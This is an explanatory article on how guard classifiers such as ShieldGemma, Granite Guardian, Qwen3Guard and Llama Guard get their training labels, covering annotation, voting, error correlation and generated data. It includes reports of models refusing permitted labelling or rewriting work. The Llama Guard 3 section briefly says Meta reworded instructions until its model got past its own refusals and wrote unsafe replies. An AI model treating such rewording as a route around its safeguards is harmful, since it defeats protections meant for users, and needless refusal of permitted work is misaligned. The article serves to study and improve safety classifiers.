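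Much of that gain probably came from finding rare violations. Selection is less necessary for this with generated data because a developer can request as many violations as it wants. About 41 percent of ShieldGemma's test examples broke the policy, whereas violations were rare in OpenAI's random production samples. With generated text, selection more likely helps mainly by avoiding repetitive or easy examples, and OpenAI's result gives little indication of how large that benefit is.

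### IBM's three rounds of annotation

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM also had people label uncertain cases for its guard model. In the first round, annotators labelled 7,000 pairs, each with a prompt from HH-RLHF and a new reply from one of three language models. The team trained early versions of the guard on these labels, then used those versions to score unlabelled pairs. Annotators next labelled 1,000 pairs on which the guard was least confident, 400 that it had classified as unsafe and 600 as safe.

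Unlike Google, IBM measured the uncertainty of the classifier it was training, which had already learned from labels made under the same guidelines. But the classifier had flagged only 409 of 11,000 replies as unsafe. If the 400 replies that annotators labelled came from those 409, they included nearly everything the classifier flagged, whether it was confident or not. That part of the round would be closer to OpenAI's selection of high-scoring messages than to selection by uncertainty.

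The last round covered about 2,000 generated pairs. For these pairs, Mistral's Mixtral models wrote harmful prompts from a taxonomy, disguised versions of those prompts, and hard negatives. For the hard negatives, the team sometimes instructed the replying model to comply or refuse, so the data included needless refusals as well as answers.

The two companies also calculate a guard's confidence differently. With Google's published settings, *ShieldGemma* compares only the tokens "Yes" and "No". Granite Guardian adds up variants of each word:

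$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} P(u)}{\sum_{u \in U} P(u) + \sum_{s \in S} P(s)}$$

*U* is the set of tokens among the 20 most likely that contain "yes", and *S* is the set that contain "no", ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.01, "No" 0.38 and "no" 0.15. ShieldGemma's formula gives 0.40/0.78, or 0.51, and Granite Guardian's gives 0.41/0.94, or 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, the verdict changes from unsafe to safe. The score's distance from the threshold also grows from 0.01 to 0.06, which could move the example out of a batch chosen for uncertainty.

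### Majority votes on difficult examples

Both companies had three people judge each example, and Google used the majority verdict as the label. Google's raters also saw the prompt when they judged a reply. A majority vote helps least on the examples that uncertainty sampling tends to select. If each rater independently judges an easy example correctly 90 percent of the time, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. If each is right only 60 percent of the time on a borderline example, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. A two-to-one vote also produces the same training label as a unanimous one, so the classifier doesn't learn which cases divided the raters.

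People may find it easy to label examples that confuse a model, especially when the policy is clear. Padhi and colleagues at IBM report agreement scores between annotators of 0.894 for unethical behaviour in prompts and 0.670 for jailbreaking in replies, so some categories need clearer guidelines or more annotators than others. All 18 annotators lived in the United States, eight of them in Florida, so people elsewhere might read a remark about nationality or religion differently, even where these annotators agreed.

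OpenAI checked labels after annotation as well. It split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and had each model score the half it had not seen. Auditors then read some of the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30 percent of the examples they read had the wrong label, annotators relabelled all the examples where the two differed. This can catch careless mistakes, but not a misreading of the policy that affects labels in both halves.

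### Swapping identity terms

After the raters finished, Google's team added training examples to make ShieldGemma treat different groups alike. A language model looked for identity terms in the text, such as "male" or "Japanese". The software picked another term at random from the same category, and a model rewrote the text to use it, keeping the meaning and correcting the grammar. People removed bad rewrites, and the rest kept the label of the original.

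Most insults should keep their label when the group they name is changed. "Write a post saying that Japanese people are dishonest" would still be hate speech if it named any other nationality. A classifier trained on several versions of an insult should be less likely to treat one group's name as a sign of harm. But the copies repeat any mistake in the original label.

Replacing one group with another should change an example's label when the harm depends on facts about the original group. ShieldGemma's harassment policy forbids the denial of tragic events, so a request for a post claiming that the Armenian genocide never happened breaks it. If the software replaces "Armenian" with "Norwegian", the old label is wrong because the post would deny an event that did not happen. Words with several meanings can also be replaced wrongly. For instance, a model that treats "black" in "black cats"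 as an ethnic term might write about "Latino cats", and auditors should delete that example.

The Norwegian example is worth relabelling and keeping as a hard negative. Google's auditors removed bad examples, but the team does not describe relabelling any. The team also does not say how many examples the identity-group swaps added or how much they reduced bias, and it acknowledges that the swaps can still produce inconsistent labels.

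## Language models as labellers: Qwen3Guard and the reliability of generated labels

Google used 45,000 human judgments to label 15,000 examples for ShieldGemma, or three per example. At that rate, labelling Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples would take more than 3.5 million judgments. People annotated some of this data, but Qwen's team relied on other Qwen models to label it at scale.

### How Qwen's models labelled the data

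Anthropic's pipeline appears to take each example's label from the instruction given to the generator, whereas Qwen's team labelled each example after a model had written it. A generator wrote prompts around chosen keywords, and base models and other sources supplied the replies. Several Qwen models then voted on the label of each finished example. On a validation set labelled by people, the labels chosen by vote had an F1 above 0.9.

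The team also translated examples into 15 more languages. If a translated copy keeps the original's label, it keeps any mistake in that label too. Translation can also make an insult milder or harsher, so that a correct label no longer fits.

To remove some of the remaining errors, the team split the data into halves, trained Qwen3-32B on one half and had it relabel the other, then did the same with the halves swapped. The split matters because a model can memorise wrong labels and would repeat them when relabelling its own training data. Like OpenAI's similar check in 2022, this can fix scattered mistakes but not an error that occurs throughout both halves.

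Relabelling raised the average F1 of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard by 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on whether the model judged prompts or replies and how strict its setting was. The largest gain, 3.3 points, was on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. The score barely changed on several other benchmarks.

### The "controversial" label

Most guard models divide text into safe and unsafe, but public datasets differ on where the boundary lies. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that contains nothing plainly forbidden but could be harmful in some contexts. Qwen presents this label as a way for developers to adjust strictness, since controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

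Qwen3Guard labels an example "controversial" if a strict guard model flags it and a loose one passes it. The team made one guard strict and the other loose by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. For example, a pupil might ask the school's homework assistant for one sample paragraph to imitate. A strict guard could flag this as graded work, while a loose one could pass it as help with style.

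The October 2025 technical report contradicts itself about how to train the two guards. It states that more safe examples make a model more permissive, which fits the team's experiment with a 2:1 ratio, but it also says the strict guard was trained with more safe examples. Presumably one passage swaps the names. The final labels should be the same either way, since they depend only on where the two guards differ, but anyone repeating the method would have to test which mixture produces which guard.

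The third label helps most with prompts. These are F1 scores for the four-billion-parameter version before the relabelling by Qwen3-32B.

| Prompt benchmark | Trained with two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

A guard with only two labels has to use one boundary, and here it falls between the two modes on every benchmark. But Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. For the eight-billion-parameter version, this gives an average of 90.0 on seven English prompt benchmarks, compared with 86.2 for strict mode alone and 86.3 for loose mode alone. The higher figure isn't meaningless, because a developer with a clear policy and some labelled examples can choose the right mode, but matching it would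 require the developer to choose correctly every time.

The "controversial" label also doesn't mean that people disagree about an example. Two guards trained on the same wrong labels will agree with each other, and they may disagree about a plain insult in a language they handle less well. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the eight-billion-parameter version scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode in English, compared with 88.4 and 43.5 in Arabic. The Arabic prompts may be milder, but the guard may also be labelling prompts "controversial" when it is uncertain. Either way, a developer who chose loose mode after testing it in English would get much weaker protection in Arabic.

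### Labels for single tokens

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scores every token as it arrives, so it needs to learn where in a reply the harm begins. Anthropic's first output classifier was trained to predict the whole reply's label at every token, which penalised it for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful reply as harmless. Qwen's team instead tried to find the first unsafe token in each harmful reply.

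Several language models write continuations for each opening section of an unsafe or controversial reply. The non-streaming Qwen3Guard then judges the completed replies, and the section passes the first test if it labels at least 85 percent of them unsafe or controversial. The team chose this threshold because it matched human annotations well in pilot experiments.

This test alone would often place the boundary too early, because models can continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, therefore judges the opening by itself and is told not to guess what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which both tests indicate harm. That token and all later ones receive the reply's label, and all earlier ones count as safe.

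Here is an invented case with 20 continuations, in which the homework assistant writes the pupil's essay.

| Reply so far | Unsafe continuations | Larger model's verdict | Token label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of course! | 9 of 20 | Safe | Safe |
| Of course! Here is your finished essay: | 19 of 20 | Safe | Safe |
| Of course! Here is your finished essay: By 1914, Europe's alliances had | 20 of 20 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

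The second row passes the 85 percent threshold, but the assistant has not yet written any of the essay. The larger model's verdict prevents that row from becoming the boundary.

Every token after the boundary counts as unsafe, even if the reply becomes harmless again. In one of the team's examples, a reply about carbon monoxide poisoning ends with sound advice on ventilation, and this method would label that advice unsafe. Such labels suit software that has to stop a reply at the first harmful token, but they would be unreliable for deciding which sentences a moderator should delete from a finished reply.

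The team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in test replies, because annotators often disagree about single tokens. The first token that the streaming guard flagged fell within the marked sentence in about 86 percent of 813 ordinary replies. The guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of 569 replies that included the main model's reasoning. The team removed the examples on which annotators disagreed, so the guard probably does worse on less clear-cut replies.

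### What an F1 above 0.9 guarantees

F1 falls as unsafe items become rarer, so the score for Qwen's voting models doesn't apply to every source of text. Suppose a labelling model has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and it labels 10,000 items from each of two sources.

| | Half the items unsafe | 5 percent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items it labels "unsafe" | 4,500 of 5,000 | 450 of 500 |
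| Safe items it labels "unsafe" | 250 of 5,000 | 475 of 9,500 |
| "Unsafe" labels that are correct | 95 percent | 49 percent |
| "Safe" labels that are correct | 90 percent | 99 percent |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The model performs equally well in both columns, but in the second, more than half of the texts it labels "unsafe" are harmless, and a guard trained on those labels would learn to block harmless text. Generated datasets usually contain many unsafe examples, so they are closer to the first column, while live traffic is closer to the second. A developer who uses the same model to label live traffic could have people review just the 925 flagged items, which would correct all the false alarms and leave only 50 missed violations among the other 9,075.

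In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, label 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku flagged 22 percent as toxic, whereas crowd workers had flagged 7.6 percent, so at most about a third of Haiku's flags could match the crowd's labels.

### How closely models agree with people

Raw agreement is misleading when most items belong to one class, as OpenAI found with its annotators. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

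$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of items on which two labellers agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its own usual proportions. If a person and a model each call 85 percent of replies harmful, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15², or 0.745. If they actually agree on 83 percent, kappa is only 0.33.

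*MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of harmful replies from AI counsellors, reports similar figures. A model's verdicts matched those of two experts on 78 to 87 percent of replies, but kappa was between 0.33 and 0.39. The model flagged over 90 percent of the replies that the experts considered harmful, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms.

Agreement is higher on simpler questions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the guard model WildGuard only had to decide whether a reply was a refusal. On replies where the three human annotators agreed, it matched their label 96.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.93. Refusals are also easier to recognize than harm, so developers can probably trust a model more to filter refusals than to label harm.

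Agreement also depends on the number of labels. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi when a model and native speakers labelled exchanges as safe or unsafe. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators chose between four labels, including "ambiguous", and kappa averaged 0.63 across languages. Different data and models could explain some of the gap. But *IndicSafeEval* also found lower agreement on its finer scale, so binary labels seem to hide some disagreement about degree.

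Borderline text is harder still to label. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a benchmark in 13 language settings with model-generated labels. In its validation study, ten people judged each item, and an individual's verdict matched the model's label 81.6 percent of the time. Agreement was 88.1 percent on the original queries and 72.6 percent on replies designed to fall near the boundary of a rule. These replies resemble the hard negatives that guard developers generate, so labels on hard negatives are likely to be disputed more often than labels in the developers' data as a whole.

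Human annotators also disagree with each other, which limits how high a model can score against their labels. If individual annotators match the majority 90 percent of the time, a model that does the same is as reliable as one of them. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), human annotators of election-related posts agreed with each other less than the models did, and their labels varied with their demographic background. A model that disagrees with one group of annotators might agree with another.

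Consistency between models doesn't make their labels correct, however. When Yue and Vance ran Haiku again on about 60,000 comments, only 2.4 percent of its flags changed, so it repeats most of its mistakes. Different models are less consistent. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that every pair of models tested, including pairs from the same family, gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

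### Errors that follow a pattern

Yue and Vance found that Haiku often mistakes direct address for hostility. It called the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without "you" or a related word and 51 percent of those with four or more such words. For a single crowd worker, judged against the others, the rates were 6 and 10 percent, so the difficulty of the comments explains little of the increase in Haiku's rate. All seven language models in the study had the same bias to some degree.

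A guard trained on such labels could learn to treat "you" as a warning sign. Haiku showed the bias in comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. Developers who label only chatbot conversations may therefore avoid this error, but adding public social media comments to the training data could introduce it.

The wording of the labelling prompt can change many labels. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve prompts with the same definition of harm and used each to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. Sonnet labelled between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Most of the variation came from small changes of phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead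 of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points across the twelve prompts. It varied by 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and not at all for harassment. The harassment result is weak evidence of reliability, because Sonnet labelled no replies in that category harmful under any prompt. Copyright cases are often ambiguous, for example when a reply closely paraphrases a protected text. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was best, so a developer would need to test several wordings on a small human-labelled set before using one to label a million examples.

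The style of a reply can also affect how a model labels it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed the style of replies and found that the share of harmful replies a safety judge missed rose by up to 0.24. This is a particular risk for generated data, since one generator may write most of the harmful replies in the same style. The labels could look accurate on that generator's text and become much less accurate when the developer switches to another.

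Finally, a labelling model may not answer. In 198 of the 13,665 threads in Yue and Vance's sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no permitted answer for at least one comment. The crowd had found 9 percent of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5 percent in the rest. The loss is small, but it falls slightly more on toxic comments, which a safety classifier needs. Refusal is more common when the task involves writing. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused between 2.7 and 32.5 percent of requests to rewrite hateful text politely, with the highest rates on a dataset that names many social groups. Choosing a label is less sensitive than rewriting an insult, so these rates probably overstate the problem for labelling. Developers should still count unanswered items by category before dropping them.

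### Why voting helps less than it seems to

Suppose three models each label 85 percent of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 = 0.94$$

If the three models always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right only 85 percent of the time, the same as one model alone.

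Real models fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same errors when they choose the better of two replies. They used five open models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges. The average correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

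$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} = 3.5$$

The figure describes how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors are spread across the judges.

Hossain and colleagues measured that accuracy directly. The table shows their results on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, next to the accuracy that three independent judges of equal skill would reach.

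| Three judges | Average accuracy | Vote if independent | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.680 |

Voting barely improved accuracy for the Gemini models. For the models from three companies, the vote was less accurate than the average judge, which can happen when two judges often share a mistake that the third avoids. Their errors were also more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of the Gemini models (0.32), so choosing labellers from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. The most accurate vote on this dataset combined six leading models with five small open ones and scored 0.713.

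Qwen's voters belong to one family, so they may share errors. Hossain and colleagues provide a rough guide to how much. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In a simple model of three labellers, each 85 percent accurate and with an error correlation of 0.37, all three share a single verdict 37 percent of the time and err independently otherwise. The majority vote is then right 0.37 × 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.94 of the time, or about 91 percent, which keeps roughly two-thirds of the gain from independent voting. Qwen's models of different sizes and generations may share more or fewer errors than two copies of one model.

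The F1 above 0.9 already reflects shared errors, because Qwen's team measured it on the result of the vote. But shared errors make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that a particular label is right, and they make the later relabelling by Qwen3-32B a weaker check, since that model comes from the same family. Qwen models also wrote some of the examples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when one model grades another's answers, it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, especially if the two models come from the same company. That result concerns factual questions, but a similar effect in safety labelling would lead Qwen's voters to overlook the same harms as Qwen's generators.

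### Libra: keeping the cases on which two models agree

Developers can also discard examples on which labellers disagree. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Libra* for a Chinese-language guard model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote harmful queries, and base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models answered them. Two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, each labelled the replies. The team kept only replies on which the two agreed, one safe and one unsafe per query, for a total of about 240,000 examples.

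A high rate of agreement between two labellers can be a bad sign, because it can mean that they make the same mistakes. If each labeller is right 85 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on about 75 percent of the examples, and 97 percent of those shared labels are correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 87 percent of the examples, but only 90 percent of the shared labels are correct.

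The filter improved accuracy on the team's human-labelled test. A guard trained on the agreed labels scored 85.92 percent, compared with 84.29 with Qwen's labels alone and 84.78 with Gemma's. But filtering also removes the borderline examples from which a guard could learn the most. Chen and colleagues added borderline examples in a second stage of training. They took harmful questions from an existing public dataset, collected replies on which Qwen and Gemma disagreed, and had GPT-4o label them. Training on about 18,000 of these harder examples gave 86.48 percent accuracy, compared with 85.56 when the second stage used easy examples.

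Roughly one in nine of GPT-4o's labels in the second stage may be wrong. For part of the test set, three people and a safety expert labelled disputed replies to questions from the same public dataset, and GPT-4o was right on 88.6 percent of these replies. Choosing between the two disputed labels at random would be much less accurate.

The written reasons that came with the labels made a larger difference than the agreement filter. A guard trained to give its label first and a reason afterwards was 86.48 percent accurate, compared with 81.80 percent for one trained on labels alone and 82.34 percent for one trained to give the reason first. In use, the guard outputs just the label to save time, which may make a model trained to reason first less accurate because it has to skip that step.

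### How much wrong labels harm a classifier

Small classifiers can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), researchers randomly flipped some of the labels used to train LeanGuard, a text encoder with 395 million parameters. Each additional 10 percent of flipped labels lowered F1 by about 0.8 points, and F1 was still 80.56 with 30 percent flipped. Random errors partly cancel out because similar examples have correct labels. But if a labeller always marks direct address as toxic, the classifier can learn that rule as easily as a correct one.

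Better labels have brought modest gains in at least one case. WildGuardMix is a public dataset in which GPT-4 supplied many of the labels. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that replacing its labels with human ones on the same prompts raised a classifier's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. When the human annotators disagreed, they were mostly one step apart on a four-point scale of harm. Yes-or-no labels require a cutoff somewhere on that scale, so some of their apparent errors are disagreements about where the cutoff should be.

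HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guard's apparent failures to find wrong labels in public benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes 731 of them to wrong benchmark labels, 648 to real errors by the guard and 41 to ambiguous cases. The developers judged every case by their own constitution, so the 731 include cases where the benchmark follows a different policy. But if the same models label both the training set and the test set, the guard is scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes.

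Human labels on a fairly small random sample can expose such mistakes. Haiku's labels show comments becoming more toxic deeper in a thread, while the crowd's labels show a slight decline. In Yue and Vance's simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's result, provided the comments were sampled with known probabilities. Overall agreement with human labels would not have revealed the error. On a sample of the comments, Haiku's labels agreed with the crowd's more closely than those of Google's Gemma did when both models flagged as many comments as the crowd had, yet only Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with depth.

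## How Llama Guard's training data changed from the first release to Llama Guard 4

People labelled all the training data for Meta's first Llama Guard, released in December 2023. By the release of Llama Guard 3 in July 2024, Meta was using its Llama 3 model to label some of the replies. Each release reused data from the one before, so some of the 2023 examples are probably still in the training data for Llama Guard 4.

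### The first release: prompts and labels from people

Inan and colleagues took the first message of each conversation in Anthropic's public harmlessness data and had an internal Llama checkpoint reply to it. Meta's red team then labeled the prompt and the reply in every example, marking whether each was safe and which category it belonged to. Meta split the 13,997 examples at random, using about 10,500 to train Llama 2 7B and about 3,500 to test it.

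The taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues present it as a sample taxonomy and don't claim that their data covers it perfectly. All the examples are in English.

The dataset was small, but it gave other developers a useful starting point. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the original Llama 2 7B on ToxicChat, which follows a different policy. Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the ToxicChat training data to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it.

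### Dropping categories from the prompt

Llama Guard receives the list of categories along with each conversation, so a developer can remove categories that don't matter for a product. If every training example had listed the same six categories, the guard could have learned to apply all six regardless of the list. Inan and colleagues therefore varied the list between examples.

In the Llama Guard paper's example of the guard's format, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The reply breaks the rule on criminal planning, which covers theft. The example below shows how the augmentation could treat that reply, using only three categories for brevity.

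| Categories in the guard's prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1. Violence and hate; 2. Sexual content; 3. Criminal planning | Unsafe, category 3 |
| 1. Criminal planning; 2. Sexual content | Unsafe, category 1 |
| 1. Sexual content; 2. Violence and hate | Safe |

In the second row, the software has dropped a category that the reply doesn't violate, so the reply is still unsafe. In the third, it has dropped the violated category and changed the label to "safe". The software also shuffles the numbering so that the guard can't memorise a fixed number for each category, such as 3 for criminal planning. Since the same reply is unsafe under one list and safe under another, the guard has to use the list to classify both examples correctly.

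The method produces many training examples from one human judgment. If a reply violates one of six categories, there are 31 ways to drop one or more of the other five. However, the new "safe" labels are correct only if the annotators recorded every violation. For example, a reply that explains how to build a bomb and attack a crowd violates both the weapons and violence categories. If the annotators recorded only weapons, the software would drop that category and label the reply "safe" even though violence was still on the list. The published category counts add up to exactly 13,997 for prompts and again for replies, so Inan and colleagues appear to have counted each example under a single category. But Llama Guard's output format allows several, so they may have recorded more than the counts show.

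Results on OpenAI's moderation set suggest that Llama Guard uses the list of categories in its prompt, though the effect was small. Its AUPRC was 0.837 with Meta's own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples of each OpenAI category raised it to 0.872.

### Llama Guard 2: new labels and generated policies

In April 2024, Meta replaced its six categories with 11 of the 13 in a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta left out elections and defamation because judging them requires up-to-date facts that a guard model may not have. Meta also changed the guard's base model to Llama 3 8B.

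Meta started with the first Llama Guard's training set and obtained new labels for it. No simple rule could have converted the old labels, because the new taxonomy covers subjects that the old one didn't, such as privacy and specialised legal or medical advice. A reply that gave confident legal advice could be labelled safe under the 2023 taxonomy and unsafe under the 2024 one. In the model card, the document that accompanies a released model, Meta doesn't identify who or what produced the new labels.

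Meta also generated what it calls hard samples. It gave Llama 2 70B an existing example and asked for a different policy description that would reverse the label without changing the conversation. For example, an assistant's explanation of the odds in roulette is safe under the MLCommons categories, but Llama 2 might write a policy that forbids any help with gambling, which would change the label to "unsafe".

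Dropping categories can't produce that example, because removing a rule never makes a safe reply unsafe. The generated policies can change a label in either direction, and training on them teaches the guard to use each category's description as well as its name. But whether the label is correct depends on how Llama 2 worded the policy. If the new policy only forbids encouraging people to gamble, an explanation of the odds probably doesn't break it, and the "unsafe" label is wrong. The model card doesn't describe a check for these mistakes.

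The new training set probably also contained other data. Meta's validation set included "held-out samples from the additional Llama 3 safety data", which implies that the rest of that data was used for training. The card doesn't describe this data further or give the size of the training set.

Meta found that its training set overlapped with the test portion of BeaverTails because both draw on Anthropic's prompts. It made its own split of BeaverTails to keep training examples out of the test. Any developer who trains on the Anthropic data and tests on BeaverTails would need to check for the same overlap.

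### Llama Guard 3: Llama 3 as writer and labeller

Llama Guard 3, built on Llama 3.1 8B, followed in July 2024. It added the two missing MLCommons categories and one of Meta's own, the abuse of code interpreters, which are tools that let a model run the code it writes. It also had to work in eight languages and judge replies that drew on web searches. The English data from earlier releases had few useful examples of these tasks, so Meta collected more data from people and models and reused some from Llama 3's safety training.

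According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the replies in the earlier English data came from Llama 2 and Llama 3. In 2023, Inan and colleagues had mentioned only an internal Llama checkpoint. Meta may have added newer replies to the original set, but neither source explains the difference.

Meta needed more unsafe replies, but its models tended to refuse adversarial prompts, so it reworded the instructions until the model complied. Llama 3 then labelled the replies, which probably caught some of the remaining refusals.

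For the search tool, Meta collected some prompts and generated others. Llama 3 wrote the replies using Brave search results, so the guard could learn from text based on real web pages. For the code interpreter, one language model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another without safety training wrote code to carry them out. Meta focused on safe requests that were close to being unsafe, to reduce false positives. It isn't clear whether the labels for the code came from the first model's instructions or from a later judgment by Llama 3.

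This extra data probably helped. In Meta's internal test of code-interpreter abuse, Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 67 percent of safe examples, and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12.5 percent. But Llama Guard 2 had no category for such abuse, so the comparison can't show whether generated examples worked better or worse than the same number written by people.

Meta still used human annotators, alongside Llama 3, to clean the examples it had collected. It found that prompts were much harder than replies for both to label, and that the human labels on prompts were slightly better, especially in borderline cases. One likely reason prompts are harder is that they often leave the user's purpose unclear, while a reply shows what help the assistant gave. For example, a worried parent or a poisoner could ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but a labeller can check whether the reply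 explains how to make a toxic gas. Meta doesn't report how much better the human labels were or how many labels came from each source.

For other languages, Meta collected single- and multi-turn conversations between people and AI models. It also added harmless multilingual prompts that language models often refuse, with replies. These prompts resemble the hard negatives in other developers' datasets, but Meta chose them because models refuse them, not because they contain suspicious words.

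### Llama Guard 4: text and images together

Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and judges both text and images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 subnetworks, called experts, in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. One shared expert processes every token, and the other 16 each process only some of them. Meta kept the shared expert, removed the other 16 and did no further pretraining.

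Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists four sources of training data. Two are the datasets used to train Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier guard for single images. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reports that people wrote the prompts for the vision dataset and Meta's Llama models wrote both harmless and violating replies. The third source is new data with several images per example, usually two to five. The fourth is new multilingual data, which expert annotators wrote or Meta translated from English.

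Meta used about three text-only examples for every example with images. It doesn't report the size of the dataset, the proportions of human and generated data, or whether people checked the labels of the translated examples.

The model card doesn't specify who labelled the new data either. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, a page for developers who run the model on NVIDIA's hardware, lists the labelling method as "Human". That may be true of the new examples, but it is almost certainly not true of the whole dataset, because Llama 3 had labelled some of the replies inherited from Llama Guard 3.

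Despite the new multilingual data, Llama Guard 4's recall was 2 points lower than Llama Guard 3's in Meta's own test across seven languages other than English, and its F1 was the same. The data may still have helped, since the new base model had lost most of its experts and might have done worse without it.

Llama Guard 4 appears to be the latest release in the series. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers can use it as a drop-in replacement for both Llama Guard 3 8B and the vision guard. Meta has since turned to its Muse models, and *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the protections for one group of them. Meta may use a newer, unreleased guard with these models.

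### What Meta gained from model labels, and what became harder to check

The table shows what Meta has disclosed about each release.

| | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2023 | April 2024 | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout, pruned to 12B |
| Taxonomy | 6 categories of Meta's own | 11 MLCommons categories | 13 MLCommons categories and code-interpreter abuse | Same as Llama Guard 3 |
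| Size of data | 13,997 examples, a quarter of them for testing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Prompts | People, from Anthropic's data | The first release's prompts; source of other data not disclosed | People and language models | Earlier data; people and translation for new multilingual data; source of multi-image prompts not disclosed |
| Responses | Internal Llama checkpoint | The first release's responses; source of other data not disclosed | Llama 2, Llama 3 and a model without safety training; other sources not disclosed | Earlier data; source of new responses not disclosed |
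| Labels | Meta's red team | Labeller not disclosed; Llama 2 70B wrote policies to reverse some labels | People and Llama 3, in undisclosed proportions | Not disclosed by Meta |

Model labels made it easier to expand the guard's scope. To have as many human-labeled examples in each of Llama Guard 3's eight languages as it had in English in 2023, Meta would have needed annotators to label about 112,000 examples, and many of them would have needed to know Hindi or Thai. Model labels also make the taxonomy easier to change, because a model can relabel old examples whenever a category changes. And Meta could generate as many unsafe replies as it needed without asking people to read them all.

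Every original label in the first release came from a person on Meta's red team. For Llama Guard 3, nobody outside Meta can tell how many labels came from Llama 3, or whether Llama 3 labelled a larger share of the Hindi data than of the English data. Llama 3 also generated many of the replies, so, as with Qwen3Guard, the labeller may miss the same harms as the generator. A comparison with human labels in each language could reveal such mistakes, but Meta hasn't published one.

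Mistakes can also pass from one release to the next, because Llama Guard 4 reused data from Llama Guard 3, which had reused English data from the first release. Meta relabelled the original examples in 2024, which may have corrected some errors and introduced others.

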